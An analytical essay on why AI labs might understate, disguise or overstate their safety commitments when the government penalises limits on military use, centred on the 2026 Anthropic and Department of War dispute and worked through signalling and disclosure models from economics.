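# Incentives for AI Labs to Understate or Disguise Their Safety Commitments

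## What a safety commitment is and how it can be played down

AI labs develop large general-purpose models. A safety commitment is any limit a lab sets on what it builds, what it releases or what customers may do with its models, whether the limit is in a policy, a contract or the model itself. Governments also buy these models, and may dislike limits that apply to their own agencies. In February 2026 the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) declared Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. Within hours OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a deal with the department and said the deal kept the same two limits.

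If the state punishes only one of two labs that hold similar limits, all labs may learn to give such limits up. They may also learn to keep the limits but talk about them less, or to write them down as promises to obey the law. Outsiders then no longer know about a protection that still exists, which matters later because a lab can easily remove a limit that few people knew about.

### The forms a commitment takes

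The most public form of safety commitment is the safety framework, a document in which a lab lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the protections it will apply if a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that frameworks commonly include provisions for oversight and for revising the text. Anyone can read a framework and compare its versions. METR's index of *Published company policies* holds nine dated versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023 to the one that took effect in July 2026. But that policy allows redactions in the risk reports Anthropic publishes under it, and a lab can revise its own framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential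 Opacity* (2026) notes that Anthropic consulted no affected parties, safety researchers or government bodies before a revision that outside observers called a significant weakening.

A usage restriction is a contract or policy term that forbids certain uses of a model. A lab usually posts its general usage policy online, but often only the lab and the customer know the terms they have negotiated. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that an agency buying commercial software starts from the vendor's own usage policy. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited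 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see how the department used the model. Removing a usage restriction takes a new agreement, and a large customer can press for one.

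A technical safeguard is built into the model or the software around it, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests or a filter that blocks them. Outsiders mostly discover a safeguard when it stops something they are trying to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial model and not the government version. Anthropic then worked with the agency to allow the uses it needed. Who can remove a safeguard depends on where the model runs. Anthropic cannot alter a Claude model once it is on the Department of War's systems, and has to train a replacement, which the department tests before use. OpenAI serves the department from the cloud. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the company has full discretion over its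 "safety stack", the filters and monitoring that it runs around the model and can continue to update.

The last kind of commitment is a public statement, such as a blog post or an essay by the chief executive. Everybody can see it, but the speaker can let it lapse by not repeating it. Labs often put one limit in several of these places, so two labs can announce the same limit and be bound by it to very different degrees.

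### Visibility and independence

Visibility is how easily outsiders (the public, customers, staff, the state) can learn that a commitment exists and what it covers. A baker who keeps nuts out of the kitchen can put a sign in the window or tell no one. The bread is equally safe either way, but only the sign lets a customer with an allergy choose the shop for that reason, or complain if the baker starts using nuts. A commitment can also be visible to some audiences and not others. For example, the engineers who trained a model to refuse certain requests know about the refusals, but a procurement officer who has read only the contract may not.

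Independence is how far a commitment still binds if the state changes its law or policy, or wants the limit lifted. A bar's rule against serving anyone under 25 is independent because it doesn't change with the law. If the bar instead promises to serve nobody under the legal drinking age, and the legislature lowers that age from 21 to 18, the bar can serve 18-year-olds without breaking its promise.

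Contract language can make independence hard to judge. OpenAI agreed that the department may use its models for "all lawful purposes", a version of the "any lawful use" term, which permits any use the law allows. It also maintains that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes in the law would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not achieve this, because American courts take "lawful" to mean lawful at the time a party acts under the contract. They cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which regulators had promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting treatment for taking over failing ones, and Congress then abolished that treatment. The contracts required the banks to comply with all applicable statutes, which on their reading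 included future ones. The government might owe damages for the change, but the new law applied. A clause that expressly froze the law would raise a separate question, but the experts they asked had never seen one in government procurement, and they doubt that it would hold against the United States. Tillipman is a little less certain. She thinks the contract gives OpenAI's reading limited support by citing the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, and OpenAI has not published the full text.

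Much also depends on who interprets the limit. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) identifies this as the main difference between the two companies' positions. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws and department policies that the government interprets and applies. The government has a serious reason to prefer OpenAI's arrangement. Under Anthropic's terms, a private contractor would in effect decide which lawful military uses were off limits, and commanders would have to plan for the possibility of losing a tool during an operation.

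### Four responses to pressure

A lab under pressure to lift a limit can keep it openly, keep it quietly, restate it as a promise to follow existing law, or drop it. Anthropic kept its two military limits openly. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) conceded that some mass domestic surveillance may currently be legal but still refused to support it, arguing that the law had not caught up with AI. A lab keeping the same limit quietly might delete it from its written policy but leave the filter running. Real examples are hard to find because a lab that does this doesn't disclose it.

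| Response | What the lab tells outsiders | A lawful use that the limit used to forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it openly | The whole limit | Still blocked |
| Keep it quietly | Less than the whole limit, or nothing | Still blocked |
| Restate it as following the law | Only that it will obey the law | Blocked if the old limit survives underneath, allowed if it does not |
| Drop it | That the limit has gone, or nothing | Allowed |

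A lab understates a safety commitment when it keeps the commitment but says less about it than is true. The simplest way is to keep a limit without mentioning it. A lab can also disguise a limit by restating it as legal compliance, provided that it would still refuse something the law permits. Understatement can be distinguished from abandonment by checking whether the lab still prevents a use that the law allows but the old limit forbade.

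It is not yet clear whether OpenAI's agreement gave up any limit beyond the law or kept one and played it down. The published clause forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" a list of legal authorities, and EFF, the digital-rights group, asks what "unconstrained" means and who decides. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* similarly distinguishes barring a use from trusting legal compliance to prevent it. Going by the clause alone, OpenAI gave up any such limit. But if its filters would block a lawful surveillance request, the limit still exists and the contract language plays it down. Tillipman observes that outsiders cannot tell whether the "all lawful purposes" clause or OpenAI's control of its filters would prevail in such a conflict.

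OpenAI may instead have overstated its safety commitments. It advertised its limits to the public as "red lines", and if neither the contract nor the filters go beyond the law, it claimed more safety than it had. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, reports a similar pattern, in which companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. A lab may overstate its commitments to attract customers and staff who want safe products, and understate them if it fears a customer or government that sees limits as an obstacle. The same lab could do both at once, to different audiences.

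A lab can drop a limit openly. In February 2026, the same month it refused the department, Anthropic removed from its framework the commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. The company cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one lab's pause achieves little while its rivals carry on. The new version also introduced reports in which Anthropic explains why it continues to develop and deploy its models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic was therefore disclosing more while promising less, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that pressure makes labs disclose less.

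### What a penalty may attach to

Uneven treatment means that the state responds differently to firms whose commitments are alike in substance. Whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments were alike is disputed. Duffy compares the two companies' red lines in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* and finds much the same limits. The government can answer that Anthropic demanded exceptions to lawful use and OpenAI did not. Tillipman (2026), in a law school paper on the dispute, complicates both views by arguing that OpenAI's control over its own cloud and filters may constrain the military more in practice than the contract terms Anthropic wanted. A fair comparison has to look at both the written terms and how they operate, since commitments can match in one respect and differ in the other.

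The lesson other labs draw will depend on what they think triggered the penalty, which may have been the limit itself. The order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) names Anthropic's refusal as the impetus, and the government argued in California that it would have reached the same assessment had the company refused without any public statement. If so, silence protects a lab only until the customer runs into the limit, and the safest course is to drop the limit rather than enforce it through a hidden filter. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would forbid AI systems to refuse work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". A lab that signed it and kept such a filter would be in breach.

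The penalty may instead be for publicizing a limit. In its justification, the department complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated such passages as direct evidence of motive. If other labs read the episode this way, they have the strongest reason to understate their commitments, because a lab could keep its limit and avoid punishment just by not talking about it.

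A third possible cause is the firm's political identity. President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered agencies to stop using its products. If politics was the cause, a disfavoured lab gains little by rewording its policies and would do better to improve its relations with the administration. A favoured lab can state its limits openly.

Labs can act on a reading before they know whether it is right, and an unexplained penalty may change behaviour more widely than a clear one. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes two policy analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who predicted after a separate export-control action against Anthropic that arbitrary and unexplained interventions would make companies slow their releases. Their forecast concerns product launches and is little evidence of whether labs will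 also hide their limits.

### Telling the incentive apart from other causes

To show that uneven treatment causes understatement, a researcher would need to find labs that changed how they described their safety commitments but not what they did. The change would have to follow the penalty and be larger among firms with more to lose from the government, such as those with defence contracts, than among similar firms without them. All three findings are needed because each has an innocent explanation on its own.

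Changes in a lab's wording are easier to track than changes in its practice, because policies are dated. Outsiders can put the same requests to a public model before and after a policy change and count the refusals, but they cannot do this on classified networks, where the pressure is greatest and even Anthropic cannot see the prompts. It is also unclear what limits other vendors had before the penalty. Three days before it was imposed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had "never raised" the company's concerns. Those vendors may have had no such limits, or they may have had them and kept quiet. A lab could also have begun to adjust before anyone was punished, because Hegseth had ordered in January that AI contracts include the "any lawful use" term within 180 days.

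Competition is the most obvious rival explanation. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) attributed that spring's loosening of safety policies to rivalry between labs and between nations, and remarked that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. But competition should weaken practice as well as wording, and it should also affect labs that sell nothing to the government. The two causes are much harder to separate when labs compete for government contracts, because losing the contract is both the competitive loss and part of the punishment.

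Cost-cutting can resemble understatement more closely. A lab will tend to weaken a safeguard that is expensive or makes a model less useful, and testing can detect that. But detailed policies are also expensive to write and defend, so a lab might shorten one to reduce legal work without changing the model. Only the timing of the change and a comparison with firms less exposed to government pressure could show whether the lab wanted to save legal work or feared the state.

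Finally, a lab may change its commitments because it has reassessed the risk. In August 2026, OpenAI publicly added safety practices after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the same weeks, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. Both companies were still discussing safety measures in public half a year after the penalty, which suggests that labs had not generally stopped talking about safety. But these measures addressed the dangers of the models themselves. Neither company was refusing the government a use it wanted, as had happened before the penalty.

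## Signalling models of what a visible commitment proves

Any lab can announce that it will not let its models control autonomous weapons. The announcement gives outsiders a reason to trust the lab only if it would have been harder to make for a lab without that scruple. Economists call such an act a costly signal. If a government punishes labs for announcing limits, fewer labs would probably announce them. In the standard model, the penalty can also deter insincere labs first, which gives outsiders more reason to believe the announcements that remain.

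### Education as a signal

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. Some are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Both kinds can acquire education, which in this example does not affect their productivity. Reaching education level r costs the less productive applicants r in money and effort, but it costs the more productive ones only r/2 because studying comes more easily to them.

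Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached level r and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who reaches r ends up with 2 − r, so is better off not studying and taking 1 if r is above 1. A more productive applicant who reaches r ends up with 2 − r/2, which is more than 1 if r is below 2. So if r is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants study, and the new recruits turn out as the employer expected.

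The employer can rely on education here because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from a degree. Even when the costs differ, there may be no suitable signal to send. Spence points out that if education came only in lumps of 1 or 3 units, one unit would not distinguish the more productive applicants and three would cost them too much. Labs may be in a similar position when a government customer offers them a contract clause they can only accept or reject.

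The model also has an outcome in which nobody studies. With two groups of equal size, the employer pays anyone without education the average, 1.5. A more productive applicant could earn 0.5 more by studying, but will not do so if studying costs more than that. The employer then never meets an educated applicant, so it sees no evidence that would lead it to change the requirement.

When the job-market signalling model is applied to AI, a careful lab corresponds to the more productive applicant, and a limit it displays corresponds to education. Customers, recruits and the public correspond to the employer, since they would reward a careful lab if they could recognise one.

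### Four ways to pay for a signal

Job applicants pay for their education in advance and cannot recover the money, whatever they do later. With other signals, the sender loses something only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted the signals that states send each other into four kinds, based on whether the sender gives something up now or later and whether its later conduct changes how much it gives up. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

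| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

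Their case study of AI labs compares two releases. OpenAI published GPT-4 with a system card, a report on the model's risks and how the company tested for them. Researchers received it well, but it did less to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. The company had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors were hurrying to catch up. Google created a fast track through its internal reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, delayed the release of its chatbot Claude, which meant giving up early sales.

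Anthropic has since done something similar on a larger scale. In April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected technology partners, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. The company gave up sales, but calling a model too capable to sell also advertises it. How much the decision proves about Anthropic's commitment to safety depends on its net cost, which outsiders can hardly estimate.

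A public limit on military use mainly ties a lab's hands, because the lab will lose customers, staff or reputation if it later drops the limit. A lab that already expects to drop it should expect to lose more, so a statement alone can meet the condition that insincere senders lose more by signalling. But this works only if outsiders know about the limit and would notice its removal. A lab that keeps its limit private still loses the business the limit rules out but sends no signal.

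Quek also ran controlled experiments on the four kinds of costly signal. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a sender more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If people judge labs the same way, a pledge that costs a lab little will persuade few of them, and a penalty could make it persuasive.

### What a penalty does to the signal

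This example uses invented numbers. Half of all labs are careful and half are careless. Outsiders know this but cannot tell which are which. A lab gains 5 if outsiders are certain it is careful and proportionally less if they are unsure, so a 50% belief is worth 2.5. A careful lab loses 2 by displaying a limit, mostly in sales it turns away. A careless lab loses 4, because it must also build safeguards it would otherwise have skipped, or risk exposure. A lab that stays silent loses nothing.

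Without a penalty, outsiders cannot assume that every lab displaying a limit is careful. If they did, a careless lab could gain 5 − 4 = 1 by displaying one, so careless labs would start to imitate careful ones. As they do, outsiders trust displays less, until a display is worth exactly 4 and a careless lab gains nothing by imitating. At that point a quarter of careless labs imitate, which makes one imitator for every four careful labs, so outsiders are 80% sure that a lab with a limit is careful. The careful labs all display their limits and gain 4 − 2 = 2. The silent labs are all careless and gain nothing.

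If the government imposes a penalty k on any lab that displays a limit, a careless lab pays 4 + k to display one, so it imitates only if outsiders' trust is worth at least that much. At k = 0.5 the trust must be worth 4.5, which means that outsiders are 90% sure that the lab is careful, and only one careless lab in nine imitates. At k = 1 the trust must be worth 5, its maximum, so above 1 no careless lab imitates. A careful lab pays 2 + k, which exceeds 5 when k is above 3, and beyond that point no lab displays a limit. When k is between 1 and 3, only careful labs display a limit, so outsiders can trust the display completely.

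| Penalty k | Labs that display a limit | Chance that such a lab is careful | Net gain of a careful lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All careful labs, a quarter of careless ones | 80% | 2 |
| 0.5 | All careful labs, a ninth of careless ones | 90% | 2 |
| Between 1 and 3 | Careful labs only | 100% | 3 − k |
| Above 3 | None | No such labs | 2.5, from staying silent |

Penalties up to k = 1 do not harm careful labs. As the penalty rises within this range, fewer careless labs imitate them, and the extra trust exactly offsets the added burden.

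Silence carries no stigma when every lab is silent, and it is worth 2.5 in the bottom row because outsiders know only that half of all labs are careful. This makes general silence hard to end. A careful lab that speaks up gains at most 5 − 2 − k, or 3 − k, which beats 2.5 only if the penalty k is below 0.5. A government that cut the penalty from 4 to 1 at that point would therefore not get careful labs to speak up. This also assumes that outsiders fully believe the first lab to speak. If they were less than 90% sure that it was careful, it would gain less than 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and silence would continue even with no penalty.

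Labs would have little reason to agree to start displaying their limits. Careful labs gain 2.5 when no lab displays its limits, compared with at most 2 when they display their own, and careless labs gain 2.5 instead of nothing. Spence found the same for job applicants in groups of equal size, who would all prefer that nobody studied to get hired. Customers and the public lose, because they can no longer tell careful labs from careless ones.

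### Penalties that differ between labs

Suppose next that the government imposes a penalty of 4 on one lab and none on another, while outsiders assume that both face a penalty of 2. At a penalty of 2, only careful labs would display limits, so outsiders take a display as proof that a lab is careful and silence as proof that it is careless. But the first lab stays silent even if it is careful, because displaying a limit would leave it with 5 − 2 − 4 = −1. The second lab displays a limit even if it is careless, because doing so leaves it with 5 − 4 = 1. Outsiders are therefore certain that the first lab is careless and the second is careful, when the chance is one half in each case.

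An audience that knew about both penalties would learn nothing from the punished lab's silence and would be more suspicious of the favoured lab's display. Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was public, so anyone judging the company could allow for it. Pressure that officials apply in private negotiations is harder to allow for, which is one reason people can infer so little from the silence of the department's other vendors.

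Spence described a related error in the job market. In his example, men and women have identical abilities, yet the market can settle into a pattern where productive men acquire education and no women do. An outside observer might then blame women's lower pay on their lack of education and look for the cause of that in their lives outside work, when the cause is what employers have come to expect from each group. Someone comparing a lab that displays its limits with one that does not could similarly look for a difference in values when the labs differ only in the penalties they face.

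Employers in the model learn how productive their recruits are, so false beliefs about them do not last. Outsiders have much less opportunity to correct false beliefs about labs, because a careless lab can go a long time without an accident that exposes it.

### Silence for fear of seeming biased

A lab may also hold back a true statement because untrustworthy people would make the same statement. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. A racist would also advise a policymaker against affirmative action. If the social scientist cares enough about not seeming racist, she will recommend the policy anyway, and the policymaker loses useful information.

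In the formal model, an official must make a decision that depends on whether 0 or 1 is true. An adviser has some evidence, which may be wrong, and reports 0 or 1. A good adviser wants what the official wants, but a biased adviser always wants the official to act as if 1 were true. Suppose the official thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or biased, and the evidence is right three times in four. If good advisers report honestly and biased ones always report 1, then an adviser who reports 0 must be good. By Morris's formulas, the probability that an adviser who reports 1 is good falls from 50% to 20% if the report proves wrong, and to 43% if it proves right, so an honest adviser damages her reputation by reporting 1 in either case. If she cares enough about her influence on later decisions, the official learns nothing from her reports.

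This is the opposite of what happens in the job market, where a stronger wish to stand out makes sincere people more willing to take on the burden of a signal, which helps them distinguish themselves. An adviser loses nothing directly by making a report. The only drawback of falsely reporting 0 is that it misleads the official, and it does so less as honest advisers report 0 more often and the official learns to discount that report.

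The Department of War could lose useful warnings in this way. A vendor that wants the military to have working weapons might believe that current models are too unreliable to control them. But a company that disliked the military would give the same warning, and President Trump's description of Anthropic as "radical left" suggests how officials might interpret it. A vendor with years of contracts ahead of it therefore has a reason to say the model is ready.

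The argument applies to some safety commitments better than others. Morris restricts it to "soft" information, such as an expert's judgement, which the adviser cannot prove. A lab's opinion about reliability is soft, but customers can read a contract term and can encounter a filter when they use the model. Morris also assumes that the official suspects bias in only one direction. Honest reporting can survive in a variant where advisers might be biased either way. Officials have good reason to suspect AI vendors of overselling, and an official who remembers this will not treat a vendor's assurance that a model is ready as a sign of good faith.

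### Silence as a sign of confidence

The best labs might also stay silent because they feel no need to prove themselves. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school*, call this countersignalling and illustrate it with a job interview. Applicants are worth 400, 700 or 900 to the employer. The medium and high applicants have good school grades and can mention them at no cost, while a low applicant who lied about grades would risk exposure, at a cost of at least 300. The interviewer also hears from a former boss, who recommends high applicants, does not recommend low ones, and has an even chance of recommending medium ones.

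If the interviewer believes that only medium applicants mention their grades, the applicants' best choices can confirm that belief. A medium applicant gets 700 by mentioning them but an average of 650 by keeping quiet, since the former boss's recommendation could lead to either 400 or 900. High applicants can count on a good recommendation, so they get 900 by keeping quiet and only 700 by mentioning their grades. The pattern holds even if the former boss is wrong about high and low applicants a quarter of the time, although high applicants then gain only 12.5 on average by keeping quiet. People can also learn to behave this way. In laboratory games that Feltovich and colleagues ran in 1995, players in the high role often stopped signalling when the other side had extra information about them, but almost never stopped when it had none.

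If medium applicants faced a penalty of more than 50 for mentioning their grades, they would do better to keep quiet. High applicants could then no longer stand out by staying silent, and might have to start mentioning their grades. Similarly, a government that silenced middling labs could push the most trusted labs to speak up.

Outsiders do have extra information about AI labs, such as the grades for safety practices in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But the index partly grades labs on their safety frameworks and public messaging, so a lab that went quiet would probably lose marks, and countersignalling needs a reputation that survives the sender's silence. The grades also fit the theory badly because Anthropic, which earned the highest overall grade and led five of the six categories, defended its military limits in public even though doing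 so harmed it greatly.

### How well the assumptions fit AI labs

A penalty can strengthen a signal only if it also falls on insincere labs. The Department of War punished Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits, and a lab that had adopted the same limits for show could have dropped them when asked. Suppose, in the numerical example, that careless labs quietly give in and escape the penalty while careful labs bear it. A quarter of careless labs still imitate, and outsiders remain 80% sure that a lab making the commitment is careful, so the penalty adds no credibility. A careful lab gains 4 − 2 − k from committing, so it stops once k exceeds 2, a lower threshold than before. If outsiders can watch the negotiation, though, they learn a good deal from a lab's refusal, and less from its original announcement, because a lab that was only pretending would have given in.

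The gap between a careful lab's cost of 2 and a careless lab's cost of 4 depends on how hard the limit is to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists ease of faking among the main problems with signals of good intent, along with perverse incentives that can change a signal's meaning over time. Limits that apply on classified networks are easy to fake because almost no outsiders can test them. If displaying such a limit also cost a careless lab only 2, it would not show which kind of lab was displaying it, whatever the penalty.

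Careful and careless labs may also value trust differently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It argues that sunk and installment costs would fail as signals because an aggressive state gains more from seeming restrained than a restrained state does, and so would match whatever the restrained state spends. A careless lab might likewise gain more from trust than a careful one if trust spared it an inspection that the careful lab would pass anyway. If trust is worth 7 to careless labs and 5 to careful ones, careless labs stop imitating only at k = 3, where careful labs give up too, so no penalty separates the two.

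The example also assumes that being trusted has value. If the reward were 2 instead of 5, it would only just cover a careful lab's costs, and any penalty would stop the lab from announcing its commitment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a possible source of this reward. One provider supplies an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Bad advice from the chatbot hurts the agencies, so they are willing to pay for safety, and competition makes them invest more in it than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider earns only the access fees it can negotiate, so it captures only part of the benefit of its own safety work and may do too little.

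That supports the premise for ordinary errors, but Tsoy's model covers only those and not catastrophic risks. The businesses in the model also pay for safety that protects them, whereas a limit on mass surveillance protects people other than the customer and leaves a customer who wants to carry out surveillance worse off. The reward for such a limit has to come from other buyers, staff or the public. Anthropic gained users after the government's ban, which is some sign of a reward, but there is no reason to expect it to match the penalty.

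Reputation matters more for labs than for job applicants. Spence limited the model to markets with many senders who appear too rarely to build a reputation. Frontier labs are few and sell to the same agencies repeatedly, so the fear of exposure could keep a lab honest even if a false display were no harder to make than a true one. But a signal sent today cannot rule out that the lab will change. Its leaders can leave, or want different things once they have more power, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A lab can also keep one commitment and drop another, as Anthropic did when it kept its military limits but dropped its commitment to pause.

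Finally, the example lets a lab either show a limit to everyone or keep quiet. Real labs address several audiences. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that signals sometimes confuse part of their audience. A lab under pressure may look for wording that customers will read as a limit and officials will read as a promise to obey the law.

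## Disclosure models of silence and of limits tied to the law

Whether ambiguous wording or silence helps a lab depends on what each audience concludes from it. Economists study this with disclosure models. In most of them, the audience can verify anything the sender reveals, so the sender can keep quiet but cannot lie. In signalling models, by contrast, the audience cannot verify what the sender claims, such as a job applicant's productivity.

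### Why silence looks like bad news

Suppose the strength of labs' limits ranges from 0 to 10, with equal numbers of labs at every level. Customers value a lab more the stronger they think its limits are, and any lab can prove their strength for free. If every lab stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 5, so labs above 5 would do better to publish. Customers would then realise that the silent labs lie between 0 and 5 and average 2.5, so labs above 2.5 would publish too. This continues until the only labs with no reason to publish are those with no limits.

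Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument in 1980 as Milgrom did in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom's version concerns a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold data or report it vaguely, but cannot misreport it. A buyer who hears that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it does not exceed it by much. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst that the report allows, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything relevant to the purchase.

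The proof assumes that the buyer can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Under that assumption, labs could not gain by understating their commitments, because customers would assume that a lab had no limit it didn't mention. Milgrom suggested relaxing the assumption by making it uncertain how much data the seller has. A seller with bad news can then pass for one with no news. In the same way, a lab that has published nothing about military surveillance may have no limit on it, or may never have considered the question.

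Milgrom also analysed the case of a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the least favourable one he reports. A lab with long policies and impatient readers could leave out a real limit simply because other limits impress customers more.

For an audience that dislikes limits, a limit is bad news. Defence officials who reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would therefore assume that a silent vendor had limits, and vendors without any would hurry to prove it, for example by accepting an "any lawful use" term. Once most vendors have accepted the term, a lab that declines it reveals that it probably has a limit, even if it has never mentioned one.

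### When disclosure has a price

Firms withhold a lot of information in practice, and the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia offered an explanation in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets out Verrecchia's model. A manager has information about an asset's value and chooses whether to share it with traders. Sharing it lowers the asset's value by a fixed amount, for example because competitors can use the information. If the manager says nothing, traders cannot tell whether the news is bad or is good but not good enough to justify the loss.

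If publishing costs a lab 2 in the example above, labs below 4 keep quiet. Their average is 2, so a lab at exactly 4 gets 2 whether it stays silent or publishes (4 − 2). A cost of 3 raises the threshold to 6, and at a cost of 5 or more no lab gains by publishing. Verrecchia proved that the threshold always rises with the cost, and that a cost of zero brings back full disclosure. Values in his model have no upper limit, so some managers have news good enough to disclose however high the cost.

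*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as any information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. A safety limit meets this definition if the government cancels contracts with labs that publicise one, even if competitors could learn nothing from it.

A fixed penalty silences the labs with the weakest limits first, but a government that dislikes limits would probably punish strong ones more. Suppose it takes away 40% of the value of any published limit, and labs below some threshold stay silent. A lab at the threshold keeps 60% of its limit's value by publishing. If it stays silent, it earns the average of the labs below it, which is 50% of that value. It therefore publishes, and then so does every lab below it. If the government takes 60%, the lab at the threshold keeps only 40% by publishing and does better to join the silent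 labs. Their average rises, the next lab joins them, and this continues until every lab is silent. The tipping point is 50% only if labs are evenly spread, but the example shows that a slightly harsher penalty could change the behaviour of the whole industry.

A silent lab may also be waiting for disclosure costs to fall. Zhu points out that these costs can fall over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure and could explain why some firms report late. A lab that says nothing under one administration might publish the same limit under the next. Richarson (2001), in a note also called *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's later finding that more precise information lowers the threshold too, because withholding it harms the firm more. By that logic, a lab should be more willing to publish an exact list of blocked uses than to state a general reluctance to support surveillance.

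### Speaking to customers and officials at once

Verrecchia's model has one audience, the traders. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied a sender whose two audiences cannot check its claims. They asked when the sender would tell the truth to each audience in private, and when it would do so in public.

In a simple example, a lab wants customers to think it has a limit and officials to think it has none. A reputation for having a limit is worth 5 with customers if the lab has one and 3 if it does not, because customers may find out. The same reputation with officials harms the lab by 4. If labs can speak to each audience privately, every lab tells customers that it has a limit and officials that it has none, so neither audience learns anything. If the announcement is public, a lab with a limit gains 5 − 4 = 1 by making it, while a lab without one would lose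 4 − 3 = 1, so both audiences can believe it.

Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because having each audience present removes the lab's temptation to lie to the other. Here it works only if the officials' reaction lowers the lab's payoff by between 3 and 5. Below 3, labs without a limit claim to have one, and above 5, labs with a limit deny it.

Officials who hear a lab's public statements can also keep it from being honest with its customers. Some customers want a limit and others find it a nuisance, so a lab may want to tell customers truthfully what they are buying. But if officials would punish the limit heavily, a lab that has one will deny it publicly, and customers can no longer rely on public statements. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and compare it to a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the subject will read it. A lab in this position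 would explain its limits to customers in private and keep its public documents vague.

A sender may even prefer that nobody learns the truth. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay if she thinks she has a reasonable chance, and will leave if she learns that the other will get the job. The boss wants to keep both, and so says nothing. Similarly, a lab that doesn't reveal whether it has a limit could keep both customers who would leave if they learned it had none and officials who would leave if they learned it had one. A phrase such as "unconstrained monitoring" in OpenAI's contract could have this effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

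These results change if the audiences can check what the lab reveals. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that mutual discipline then disappears, but that a sender may reveal everything in private and not in public. In the lab's case, a possible reason is that private silence makes customers suspect that there is no limit and officials suspect that there is one, so each suspicion pushes the lab to disclose. Public silence gives both audiences the same evidence, so they should reach the same conclusion, and no single conclusion is the worst for the lab with both. Publishing contracts therefore might not end strategic silence.

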